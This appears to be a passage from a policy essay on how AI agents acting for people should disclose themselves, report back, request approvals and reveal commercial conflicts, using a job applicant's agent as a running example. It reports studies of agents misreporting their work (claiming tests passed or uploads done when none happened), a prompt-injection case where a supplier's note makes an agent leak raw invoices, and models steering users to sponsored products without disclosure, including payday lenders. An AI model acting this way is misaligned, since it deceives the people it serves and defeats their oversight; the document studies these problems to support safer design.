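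A site could also admit agents and charge them more, perhaps because they ignore its adverts or because their owners seem too busy to compare prices. Meunier lists different levels of service for human and automated visitors among the reasons for identifying agents. This could mean slower pages for agents at busy times, but a site that can identify agents could also charge them different prices. The Amazon dispute contains no evidence of such pricing. Researchers could look for it by sending a labelled and an unlabelled session to the same shop at the same moment and comparing the offers.

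One remedy is to combine a duty to identify agents with limits on refusing them. A shop could refuse an agent for sending too many requests or having a known security flaw, but not merely for belonging to a competitor. Somebody would have to judge whether the shop's reasons were genuine, which would be hard because almost any refusal can be presented as a security measure. Without such limits, a general duty to identify agents to websites would mainly strengthen the largest sites. This concern doesn't apply to identifying agents to people. Usman had no shopping agent of his own to promote, and no technical means of discovering what he was dealing with.

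### Privacy and disability

A woman can call a clinic and ask what a treatment costs without giving her name. If her agent had to name her when it asked the same question, she would lose some privacy by using it. A permanent identifier could also let different websites recognise her agent and combine their data about her.

English and American contract law allow a human agent to make a contract for a client without revealing that the client exists. But the agent is then personally bound by the contract, so the other side can sue him. Nobody can sue an LLM agent, so the other side has a stronger claim to be able to reach a responsible person.

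The provider could give the agent a one-time identifier and reveal the customer behind it only if a court orders this. People could then reach the customer without knowing her name from the start. But the provider would hold a record of whom its customers' agents had contacted, which is itself a privacy risk.

Another method is selective disclosure, which the EU's rules require digital identity wallets to support. In a common version, the issuer scrambles each fact about a person separately and signs the list of scrambled facts. The holder reveals only the facts she chooses and the values needed to match them to the list. The recipient can check that the issuer vouched for those facts, but learns nothing about the rest. Ms Byrne's agent could prove to a landlord that an adult living in Ireland had authorised it to arrange a viewing, and withhold her name until she decided to go. Two landlords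 could still discover they were dealing with the same person by comparing the issuer's signature, unless the wallet used a new credential each time.

An agent's user can more reasonably stay anonymous in an enquiry than in a transaction. A seller who delivers goods on credit needs to know who owes the money, and a buyer about to visit a stranger's home has good reason to ask whose it is.

Disabled people may have more to lose when their agents are labelled as agents. A blind customer may use an agent because a shop's pages don't work with her screen reader, and if the shop blocks agents, she cannot shop there. The label might also hint at her disability. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, advises against revealing to websites that a visitor uses assistive technology. An agent's label should therefore never include the person's reason for using the agent. As more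 people without disabilities use agents, the label alone will reveal less about disability.

It is harder to solve the problem of shops that block agents. A shop could be required to make its own pages accessible before it blocks agents, or to admit agents for customers who need them. The second option would work badly if customers had to prove a disability to every shop. A credential confirming only that a customer is entitled to use an agent would reveal less, but it would still suggest that she is disabled unless people could also get it for other reasons.

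### When the applicant's agent writes to the employer

Suppose Ms Byrne is the applicant with an agent of her own, and the agent answers the invitation from Harbour Foods. Its reply could look like this:

> **Subject: Interview for the warehouse planner job (from Niamh Byrne's AI system)**
>
> An AI system wrote and sent this email for Niamh Byrne.
>
> Ms Byrne would like to have the interview on Tuesday at 10 am. She will answer the interview questions herself.
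>
> The system is allowed to arrange interview times for her, but not to accept an offer or agree terms of employment. You can reach Ms Byrne directly on the telephone number in her application.

Article 50(1) requires the AI notice because Ms Nolan may read the email. Naming Ms Byrne follows the guidelines and common sense, because the employer cannot book an interview for an unnamed applicant. Stating the limits on the agent's authority is optional, but it protects both sides if the agent later sends something Ms Byrne did not approve.

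The agent may withhold a good deal of information. Article 50 gives Harbour Foods no right to know why the applicant uses an agent, which other employers it has contacted or the lowest salary she would accept. The guidelines don't require the agent to name the product either. If Ms Nolan asks about other offers, the agent can decline to answer, but inventing an offer would be dishonest whether a person or software did it. The agent also must not deny being an AI.

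Before she applies, Ms Byrne might want to ask anonymously whether the warehouse has step-free access. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, her agent should still give her name. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to write "An AI system is writing for someone who is considering applying", since nobody is relying on her identity yet.

The company that provides her agent is responsible for the AI notice, whether or not job hunting counts as purely private use. Article 50(1) places this duty on providers, and the exemption for private use covers only deployers' duties.

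Someone who assembles an agent from open-source components for her own job search could, on a literal reading of the rules, owe the notice herself. The European Commission does not apply Article 50 to those who supply only the components, and the exemption for private use does not mention providers. An authority is unlikely to pursue her, but she could easily add the notice.

Harbour Foods should also consider whether the agent really acts for Ms Byrne. If a message in her name proposes a different interview time, replying to the address on her application is enough to check it. If the message withdraws her application, a mistake could lose her the job, so Ms Nolan should telephone her before closing the file. A delegation token would make the call unnecessary only if it covered withdrawals. Discarding every email with an AI label to avoid impostors would penalise applicants whose agents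 are honest, including some who use an agent because of a disability, and would still let through impostors who don't label their emails.

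## Reporting back to the person who gave the instructions

Ms Byrne's agent can be honest with Harbour Foods and still fail to tell Ms Byrne what it has done. She wasn't there when it filled in forms and answered emails, so she depends on its reports. Robb was in the same position when nobody had told him that a buyer was on the way to collect the keyboard.

The European Commission wants an agent to identify itself at "key steps" to the person who instructed it, but the agent need only disclose that it is an AI. It could meet this requirement by saying "This is your AI system. Everything went well", even if half the task had failed. An older body of law requires more.

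### What a human agent must tell the principal

Agency law governs people, such as estate agents and lawyers, who act for someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI, drawing mainly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Human agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know or should know, if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agents' duties. For example, an estate agent who receives a higher offer must tell the seller about it, even if the seller didn't ask. Agents must also keep accounts, disclose their own breaches and, in a dispute, show that they disclosed enough.

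The Restatement recognises only people, organisations and other legal entities as agents, so an LLM agent owes no duty to report back. Kolt treats the law as a model for designers and regulators, but points out that nobody can say for certain what an AI "knows" or "should know". A workable substitute is to treat a fact as known if it appeared in the agent's instructions or in a result from one of its tools.

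*Towards Agentic AI Governance* objects that this line of research relies on the common law and leaves out other legal systems. The objection is weaker for the duty to inform than for most of agency law, because German and French civil law also require people who act for someone else to account for what they did.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agency law also determines when a principal must perform a contract her agent made. If courts treat agreements made by software similarly, a report that arrives after the agreement may be too late.

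### Before the task

Ms Byrne can't give sensible instructions to an agent whose limits she doesn't know. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents and used them at work. The interviewees thought a developer looking for a bug needs a trace of the messages between agents and of what each agent knew when it made a decision. They thought an end user needs a summary and a plain account of what the system can't do, which one participant said companies very rarely provide. The researchers didn't interview anyone who only used such systems, so the finding about end users reflects only the opinions of people who build them.

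The catch-22 in the title is a problem of timing. One participant argued that businesses need transparency to trust a system in the long run, but first want proof that it works. Another said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. That is too late for action logs, because nobody can recover steps that the software didn't record.

Before Ms Byrne connects any accounts, her agent's provider could show her something like this:

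> This AI system can fill in application forms and write emails, but it cannot take timed tests for you. It can read your whole mailbox, including old messages, unless you limit it to one folder. It will arrange interview times without asking, but it will ask before it sends a document, names a salary or withdraws an application.

The line about the mailbox should be the most prominent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. A programmer's agent can usually work without that access, but an agent that answers scheduling emails needs a mailbox, so the option to limit it to a single folder is valuable.

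### Facts a person needs before she approves

A person's approval means little if the agent withholds a fact that would have changed their mind. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to return some goods and cancel a garden hose from a pending order. The shop could cancel only whole orders. One agent told her this, and she kept the order. Another only asked her to confirm the reason for cancelling the hose, and she agreed without learning that the other items would be cancelled too.

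The researchers had required the agent that omitted the rule to "think" by writing private notes before each step. They tested this requirement on five models from 2024 and 2025, with software playing the customers. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded without and with enforced thinking.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
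| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Success fell in ten of the fifteen combinations. More thinking did not reliably make replies to the customer longer, and sometimes made them shorter.

To find out whether missing facts caused failures, the researchers compared failed conversations with successful ones on the same task. They looked for five kinds of information: corrections of the customer's mistaken beliefs, options, constraints, consequences, and useful facts the customer had not asked for. The failed conversations most often lacked corrections and constraints. The researchers then added the missing facts to the agent's last message before the customer's decision and let the conversation continue. This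 corrected 11.7% of wrong first changes to an order or booking, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. Tasks ended well about as often with the added facts (20.3%) as with the longer message (19.0%), so missing facts account for only some of the failures.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding a simple instruction to disclose relevant facts before asking for a decision. In the retail and airline tasks combined, this raised GPT-4o's success rate with enforced thinking from 52.3% to 57.6%, almost the 57.8% it achieved without enforced thinking. Newer models may need the instruction less. The agents in these tests also worked under a shop's or airline's rules, whereas Ms Byrne's agent works for her. But she too has to approve actions based on facts that only the agent has seen.

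Sometimes the user needs to know about something the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the raw invoices.

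The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
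| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8. When the violation depended on several linked steps, 7 of 30 unsafe requests got through with each of the fuller designs. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than most people will meet, so real users will probably be less alert.

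### A good and a bad approval request

Ms Byrne has told her agent not to share anything about her health. Claire Nolan, the recruiter, asks for proof of her employment dates, and the agent assembles a file from documents in her "Work" folder. A poor request would look like this:

> **Allow this action?**
>
> Send email with attachment: employment-history.pdf
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

A better one would be:

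> **Your AI system is asking to send a document to Harbour Foods**
>
> You wrote on Monday: "Don't share anything about my health."
>
> The system would email employment-history.pdf (4 pages) to Claire Nolan, who asked for proof of your employment dates by Friday.
>
> Page 3 comes from a letter about your sick leave from March to June 2024. [Open page 3] If you leave it out, the file will not cover those months.
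>
> Sending is free, but the system cannot take the email back.
>
> [Send without page 3] [Send all 4 pages] [Do not send]

The request follows Hossain and colleagues' four design principles: quote the user's instruction, identify the exact action, state its combined effect and let the user check the evidence. It also offers an alternative to yes and no. It doesn't include a judgement that sending page 3 would be wrong, because Ms Byrne may decide that the dates matter more.

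The provider's software should take the file name, the recipient and the origin of page 3 from its own records, because a manipulated model could describe the file falsely. If the attachment changes after she approves it, the software should ask for her approval again.

### How many approvals to ask for

Ms Byrne could have her agent ask permission like this for everything it does, but she would soon stop reading the requests. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers also cite a 93% approval rate for requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may be harmless. The third of respondents who said they had become less careful are better evidence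 of what researchers call approval fatigue.

Some people turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

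According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major platforms have all adopted pauses before consequential actions, but Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Attackers may exploit it by flooding a reviewer with requests or by giving her harmless-looking summaries. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more requests to a tiring reviewer can make the outcome less safe.

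Asking a person to approve fewer actions, with better-designed requests, can stop more harmful ones. The share of harmful actions she stops is the share that trigger a request multiplied by the share of those requests she refuses. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused 45% of unsafe requests with the short description and about 76% with the best design. Asking about every action with short descriptions would therefore stop 45% of harmful actions. Asking only about riskier actions, with the best design, would stop more if those included more than about 59% of the harmful ones. If they included 80%, she would stop 61%. At the experiment's median times, 100 short requests would take her 27 minutes and 20 full ones 11 minutes. Accounting for fatigue would strengthen the case for fewer requests.

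It is difficult to choose which actions need approval. One method is to let the agent work freely in a sandbox, an isolated space where its mistakes can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. A sandbox protects the user only if someone has set its boundaries correctly. Another method is to approve a whole plan at once, but the plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, such as a letter it finds two days into the work.

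In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When they could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decisions, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

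Sensible defaults for Ms Byrne would let the agent read job adverts, draft applications and propose interview times when her calendar is free. The agent would ask her before sending documents, naming a salary, paying for anything or withdrawing an application. The provider should not offer "always allow" merely because she has approved three similar requests, since she may have been tired when she did.

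### While the agent works

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), participants wanted to do other things while the agent worked and come back later. Some asked for the agent to collect its questions into one interruption and to show clearly how its plan had changed. However, in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 48 participants preferred confirming steps during the task to confirming once at the end.

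A progress page that Ms Byrne can open when she likes would be enough for routine steps. The agent should interrupt her when it can't continue, when a deadline is at risk or when it wants to do something outside her instructions. She should be able to reject a single step without cancelling the whole approach, and to reject the approach without losing every step in it.

An agent should also interrupt the person before it brings in outside help. Suppose an employer wants Ms Byrne's CV in German, and her agent plans to send it to another company's translation agent. Under the rules that Kolt describes, a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. Neither condition is met here, so Ms Byrne's agent should tell her who would receive the CV and ask first. An agent should do the same before it uses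 help from people, such as the contractors who placed some of Muse's calls.

Kolt also asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or to the human as well. Ms Byrne would find a second stream of messages a nuisance. A better solution is for the translation agent to send her own agent a record of what it did with the CV, and for her agent to add that record to the log. Her agent should also label the translation as the work of another AI.

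### Final reports and action logs

A final report is easy to read, but the same model that did the work usually writes it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with the software's logs from 5,851 programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

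A summary is meant to leave things out, so that ratio alone is no cause for alarm. The errors are more worrying. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed when it had run none. In another, it said that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. Reports also tended to describe the original plan when the agent had departed from it, which is when the user most needs to know what it did. All the sessions involved programming, so the figures may differ for an agent that applies for jobs.

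Full logs avoid these distortions only if the software records each action itself. In one test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent reported in its running commentary that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained two. Full logs were also too long to check comfortably. In another task, people had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

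The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the original display. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that participants' confidence was slightly better calibrated with arranged evidence than with a plain log. This may be because their participants only had to compare an action with a stated instruction, whereas a task such as finding an aquarium's real prices requires looking beyond the agent's records.

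The user should get a short report that links each claim to the log entry or outside document that supports it. The software should mark a reported result as unverified if no step checked it. The complete log should remain available to the user, regardless of what the provider keeps for regulators.

Suppose Ms Byrne asked her agent to apply for five warehouse planner jobs and arrange any interviews. A bad final report would be:

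> All done! I applied for the warehouse planner jobs and your interview is sorted. Your applications look great. Good luck!

A good one would be:

> **Report from your AI system: five warehouse planner jobs**
>
> **Done:** The system applied for three of the five jobs. Harbour Foods confirmed your interview for Tuesday at 10 am. [Open the confirmations]
>
> **Not done:** The bakery's form failed twice. Applications close at midnight tonight, and you can still apply yourself. [Open the form] The airport job requires a forklift licence. The system found none in your files and did not apply.
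>
> **Assumed:** The supermarket's form required a salary. The system entered €38,000, your current pay, without asking you first, which broke your settings. You can change the figure until Friday. [Change it]
>
> **Shared:** Three employers received your CV and telephone number. With your approval, a translation agent from another company also received your CV. Nobody has checked its German version.
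>
> [Open the full log: 64 steps]

The bad report describes the plan as if the agent had completed it, so Ms Byrne would miss the midnight deadline. The good report also includes the agent's own breach, as a human agent's report would have to. The confirmation from Harbour Foods is stronger evidence of the interview than the agent's statement that it booked one, because the employer wrote the confirmation. If Harbour Foods' own agent wrote it, Ms Byrne can still phone Ms Nolan to check.

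## Disclosing commercial links and unequal performance

The agent reported to Ms Byrne that the airport job required a forklift licence. Suppose she now asks it to find her a forklift course. It could report every step accurately and still recommend the most expensive course because the school pays the agent's provider. She needs to know who profits from the recommendation as well as what the agent did. Her agent may also be worse than someone else's at finding or negotiating a good price, which can cost her money even if nobody has paid to influence it.

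### How an agent can serve someone else

Four arrangements can work against the person who instructs an agent:

- **Paid placement.** A seller pays to appear, or to appear higher, in the results from which the agent chooses.
- **Commission.** The provider earns a share of each sale. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that shopping sites charge sellers a considerable fraction of an item's price, so they earn more when customers buy dearer versions of the same product.
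- **The company's own products.** The same paper gives the example of a search for "TV" in 2018–19 that returned Apple's apps at the top and ranked Netflix in the 100s.
- **Partial coverage.** The agent can search only some of the market. Amazon blocks Muse, for example, although Shopify welcomed it, as Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reports. A Muse user who asks for the cheapest kettle may never learn Amazon's price. At Walmart, the store decides which products Muse can choose from, and shoppers can't see how it ranks them, according to Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*.

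Adverts can also reach an agent through the outside tools it calls. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found signs of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%) that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The count is a minimum because the study could not examine servers that require a login.

The adverts were rare but poorly labelled. Of 6,499 adverts, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. About two thirds of the links hid their destination. A reader of an ordinary website can see the label next to the advert, but here the label is text in the language model's input, and the model may leave it out of its answer.

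### What consumer law requires

The CMA's guidance for UK businesses includes the example of a deal comparison service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business should clearly and prominently disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched and any limitations. It should also disclose any links with suppliers and how the agent ranks results.

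Muse and Dots have launched in the UK, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026). Meta and OpenAI therefore have reason to follow this example when their agents compare deals for British consumers. An agent that cannot search Amazon should not say it has found the lowest price in the country.

In the EU, the main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It prohibits misleading omissions, in which a business leaves out or obscures information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and is likely to change her decision by doing so. Two further rules deal with search results:

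- A business that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must explain the main factors behind the ranking and their relative importance. The rule covers searches by keyword, phrase "or other input", so a request typed to an agent probably counts.
- A business may not provide search results without clearly disclosing paid adverts and payments for a higher rank. A seller that accepts a higher commission in return for a better position is paying in this sense.

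The rule on paid results is easier to enforce than the rule on misleading omissions. A company accused of a misleading omission can argue that the missing information would not have changed the average consumer's decision. The directive bans undisclosed paid results outright, so the authority does not have to show that they affected anyone.

Pouryousef and colleagues also point to Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, to label each advert and tell users on whose behalf it appears and why they are seeing it. It is unclear whether a personal agent counts as an online platform. In the US, the FTC requires disclosures to be clear and conspicuous.

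All these rules assume that a person reads the information and then chooses. Malloch and Rust (2026) ask in *Custobots and consumer law* whether legal tests built around an "average consumer" and her "transactional decision" will still be appropriate when agents buy from other agents. If Ms Byrne's agent books a course without showing her a list, she has no ranking to read. But she still decides whether to let the agent buy for her, so the provider should tell her about commissions before she gives that permission.

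### How sponsorship changes a model's advice

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The models' instructions encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at about half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well-off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

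In another test, the user had already chosen a non-sponsored flight. When the models suggested a sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with twelve models and tested defences for users. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The request is easy to make, but a user who doesn't know about the sponsorship has little reason to make it.

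A table also doesn't help if every option is bad. In a different test, the user described financial distress and the assistant's instructions told it to promote payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. They randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

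| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

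The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, perhaps because they drew attention to the sponsored books, while much of the persuasion concerned the others. The chatbot added caveats to those other books or described them flatly, and these two techniques most strongly predicted that people would choose a sponsored book. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim did reduce its influence. A warning such as "this system is instructed to make the other books sound worse" might therefore work better than a label, but nobody has tested it in a shop.

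The stakes in the book experiment were low. Participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points.

### What moves an agent that chooses alone

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed agents eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags, and recorded which product each agent chose. The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The table's last row is a rough calculation, based on the study's estimates, for a product in the shop's bottom row.

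| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| A rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| The shop's "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| A move to the top row, with a "Sponsored" tag | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose a product with a sponsored tag. But sellers usually pay for a better position too, and for two of the three models the position raised the chance of being chosen far more than the tag lowered it. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change this. The shop's own endorsement had a large effect, so a shop that sold "Overall Pick" tags could steer agents without using the word "sponsored".

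Sellers can also influence agents through wording. When the researchers had a language model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, its share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between product descriptions written by people and by language models, and the models consistently preferred the model-written ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis, found no detectable extra preference among models for their own writing. A small trader who writes her own listings could therefore lose sales whichever model her customers use. Buyers may not be worse off, since some of the model-written descriptions may have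 been clearer.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for suitable offers from 300 businesses. The customers' agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that responding fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

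When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, so a statement that an agent "searched 100 restaurants" could be true but misleading if the agent asked only four for a price. Providers should disclose how many offers the agent compared.

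These agents earned no commission, so removing conflicts of interest would not have corrected their choices. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may choose better. But a model's preferences can change without warning. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its preference from the bottom row to the top.

### When the other side has a better agent

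In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how each employee told Claude what to trade and at what price, and the agents then negotiated without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Employees exchanged the goods from only one of them, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

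Two of the other runs randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

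The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Asked to rate the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. But those with the weaker agent had no obvious way to tell that they had lost money, and most consumers wouldn't either.

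*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated consumer negotiations, also concludes that people with less capable agents face significant losses against stronger agents.

Users can gain an advantage from a good opening offer as well as from a better agent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports bargaining experiments in which agents worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the result. Project Deal's results are consistent with this, since telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the seller's asking price. Ms Byrne may therefore gain more by setting a good opening offer than by telling her agent to be tough.

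### What a person can do with the information

If Ms Byrne learns that a school pays her agent's provider, she can ask for a neutral table, check a school that pays nothing or use another service. If she learns during a negotiation that her agent is weaker than the other side's, she can do little except stop. Her provider also usually won't know what the other side is using.

Information about an agent's ability is more useful to people before they choose the agent. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards showing how each agent responds to a product's position, price and endorsements. Similar tests could show how much different agents pay for the same goods. But a provider that sells a basic and a premium agent could use the results mainly to sell upgrades. If all users upgraded, they would pay more without gaining an advantage over each other.

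During a purchase, she can use information about the deal itself. If she learns that the seller wants €65 and that similar bicycles sold for €35 to €50 last month, she has a reason to refuse, whichever agent is better. Her agent should show her this information before it accepts the price, and she should be able to set a maximum.

Disclosure won't remove the inequality between agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two other proposals, one to provide baseline services and one to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It says a solution is unlikely to come easily, but predicts that agents will help people against online platforms, which already have great power over their users. Fixed prices are a simpler protection, because weak negotiators pay the same as strong ones.

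### Disclosure or a duty of loyalty

The case for disclosure is that commissions can pay for services that would otherwise cost users money. A sponsored course may also be the best one, and an adult can decide whether to trust a recommendation from someone who earns money from it. Disclosure is also easier to enforce than a duty to give good advice, because an authority can check whether the provider disclosed a payment without deciding which course was best.

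People may see a label and follow the advice anyway, as most did in the book experiment, which is an argument against relying on labels. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, argues that the agent's loyalty to its user matters more.

Agency law requires human agents to be loyal to the people they act for. An estate agent may not secretly take money from the other side, but the client can agree to the payment if she knows the important facts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* applies this principle to a shopping agent whose provider has a deal with the more expensive of two sellers. If the agent buys from that seller for less than the user's maximum, it has helped her but breached its duty of loyalty. The FTC's proposed policy statement is narrower because it covers only secret conflicts of interest.

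A general duty of loyalty would be hard to apply. Ms Byrne might reasonably prefer a cheap course, a short one or one near her home, so a court could not easily say which recommendation was disloyal. A ban on steering is more precise. It would let the provider earn a commission but forbid it from letting the commission influence the recommendation.

Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives. A provider could do this by keeping commission data out of the language model's input and having other software add the disclosure afterwards. An auditor could then check that changing the commissions does not change the recommendations. The auditor would also have to examine which sellers the provider includes, since the provider could leave out sellers that pay no commission.

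The best rule for most purchases is to require both disclosure and this separation. Disclosure alone may be enough for an e-book. For payday loans and other products that can seriously harm the buyer, the law should forbid agents from earning a commission, because the buyer may be too desperate to heed a warning.

### A disclosure for job-training courses

Suppose Ms Byrne's provider earns a commission from some forklift schools and owns part of one. A poor recommendation would be:

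> I've found the perfect course for you! Forklift Academy has fantastic reviews and employers love it. There are cheaper courses, but they may not give you the same confidence. Shall I book it?
>
> *We may earn a commission from some links.*

A good one would be:

> **Three forklift courses, cheapest first**
>
> **We earn money if you book course 2 or 3.** The commission does not affect the order or the descriptions.
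>
> 1. **Dockside Skills:** €290, three days, starts on Monday. It pays us nothing.
> 2. **Liffey Lift School:** €340, three days, starts on Thursday. It pays us €34, and we own 20% of the school.
> 3. **Forklift Academy:** €480, two days, starts tomorrow. It pays us €48.
>
> All three lead to the licence named in the airport's advert.
>
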